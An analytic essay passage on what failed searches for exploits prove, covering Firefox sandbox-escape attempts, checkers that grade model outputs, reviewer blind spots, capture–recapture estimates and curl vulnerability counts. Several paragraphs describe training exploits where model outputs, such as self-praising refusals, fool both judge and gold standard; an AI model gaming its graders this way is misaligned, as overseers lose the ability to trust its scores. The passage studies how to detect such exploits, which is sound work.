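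A failed search is better evidence when its log shows that the searcher tried the right attacks. Researchers had escaped Firefox's security sandbox by altering the shared templates that JavaScript objects inherit from, so Mozilla locked those templates. When Mozilla later read the logs from its AI searches, it found many attempts at the same attack, and the lock had stopped them all. This is good evidence that the change blocked a whole class of attack, but it reveals little about other ways out of the sandbox.

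The search also found no exploits in Ray's stricter checkers in 100 trials for each type of task. But Ray had designed them to reject the same kinds of faulty output that the fuzzer generated. For tool calls, five successive fixes, each removing particular kinds of error, reduced the number of wrongly accepted outputs from 437 of 500 to zero. The final count of zero therefore applies only to the errors that Ray had thought to include.

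### Exploits that nobody records

Comparing two checkers cannot reveal an output that both wrongly accept. The same problem affects training when the gold standard shares the judge's errors, as with the self-praising refusals that scored well with both. The exploit can then occur thousands of times without being recorded as an exploit.

Suppose training produces 20 equally common kinds of exploit, and reviewers catch 70% of them. If reviewers always recognize the same 14 kinds, the discovery curve rises to 14 and stays flat. Every recorded kind has appeared many times, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. The other six kinds could spread to half of all rollouts without changing the curve.

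Now suppose the reviewers can recognize every kind but miss 30% of individual exploits at random. A kind that appears five times has a 0.24% chance of being missed all five times, so a flat curve would mean that few common kinds remain. The reviewers catch 70% of exploits in both cases, so developers cannot tell from the overall success rate whether the curve is informative. They need to know which kinds the reviewers miss and whether the reviewers miss them consistently.

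A second team helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, so capture–recapture fails when two teams share a blind spot. People can check for a shared blind spot by applying a different standard to a random sample of the outputs that both the judge and the reviewers accepted. If they find no exploits in 300 outputs, they can be 95% confident that exploits they would recognize make up less than about 1% of all such outputs. This check would reveal a blind spot that affects many outputs but could easily miss one that affects few.

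Fuzzers have a blind spot of this kind because they usually look for crashes. The vulnerability that had been in curl since 2001 allowed the program to reuse a connection after the user's security certificate had changed. This could let someone bypass authentication while the program appeared to work normally, so a fuzzer could have triggered the flaw and recorded nothing. Stenberg, in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, says only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in curl between January and November 2026 would probably have been avoided in a memory-safe language. A search for memory errors may also have missed many of the other 67.

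Even a fault that someone has found can go uncounted if people change what they record. curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026 to give themselves a rest. They ignored the one report that reached Stenberg by email, so their record for that month shows no discoveries. They later raised the threshold for calling a bug a low-severity vulnerability. When OSS Scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in November, they confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, as Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. They might have confirmed more under the old threshold, so the counts from before and after the change should not be plotted on the same discovery curve.
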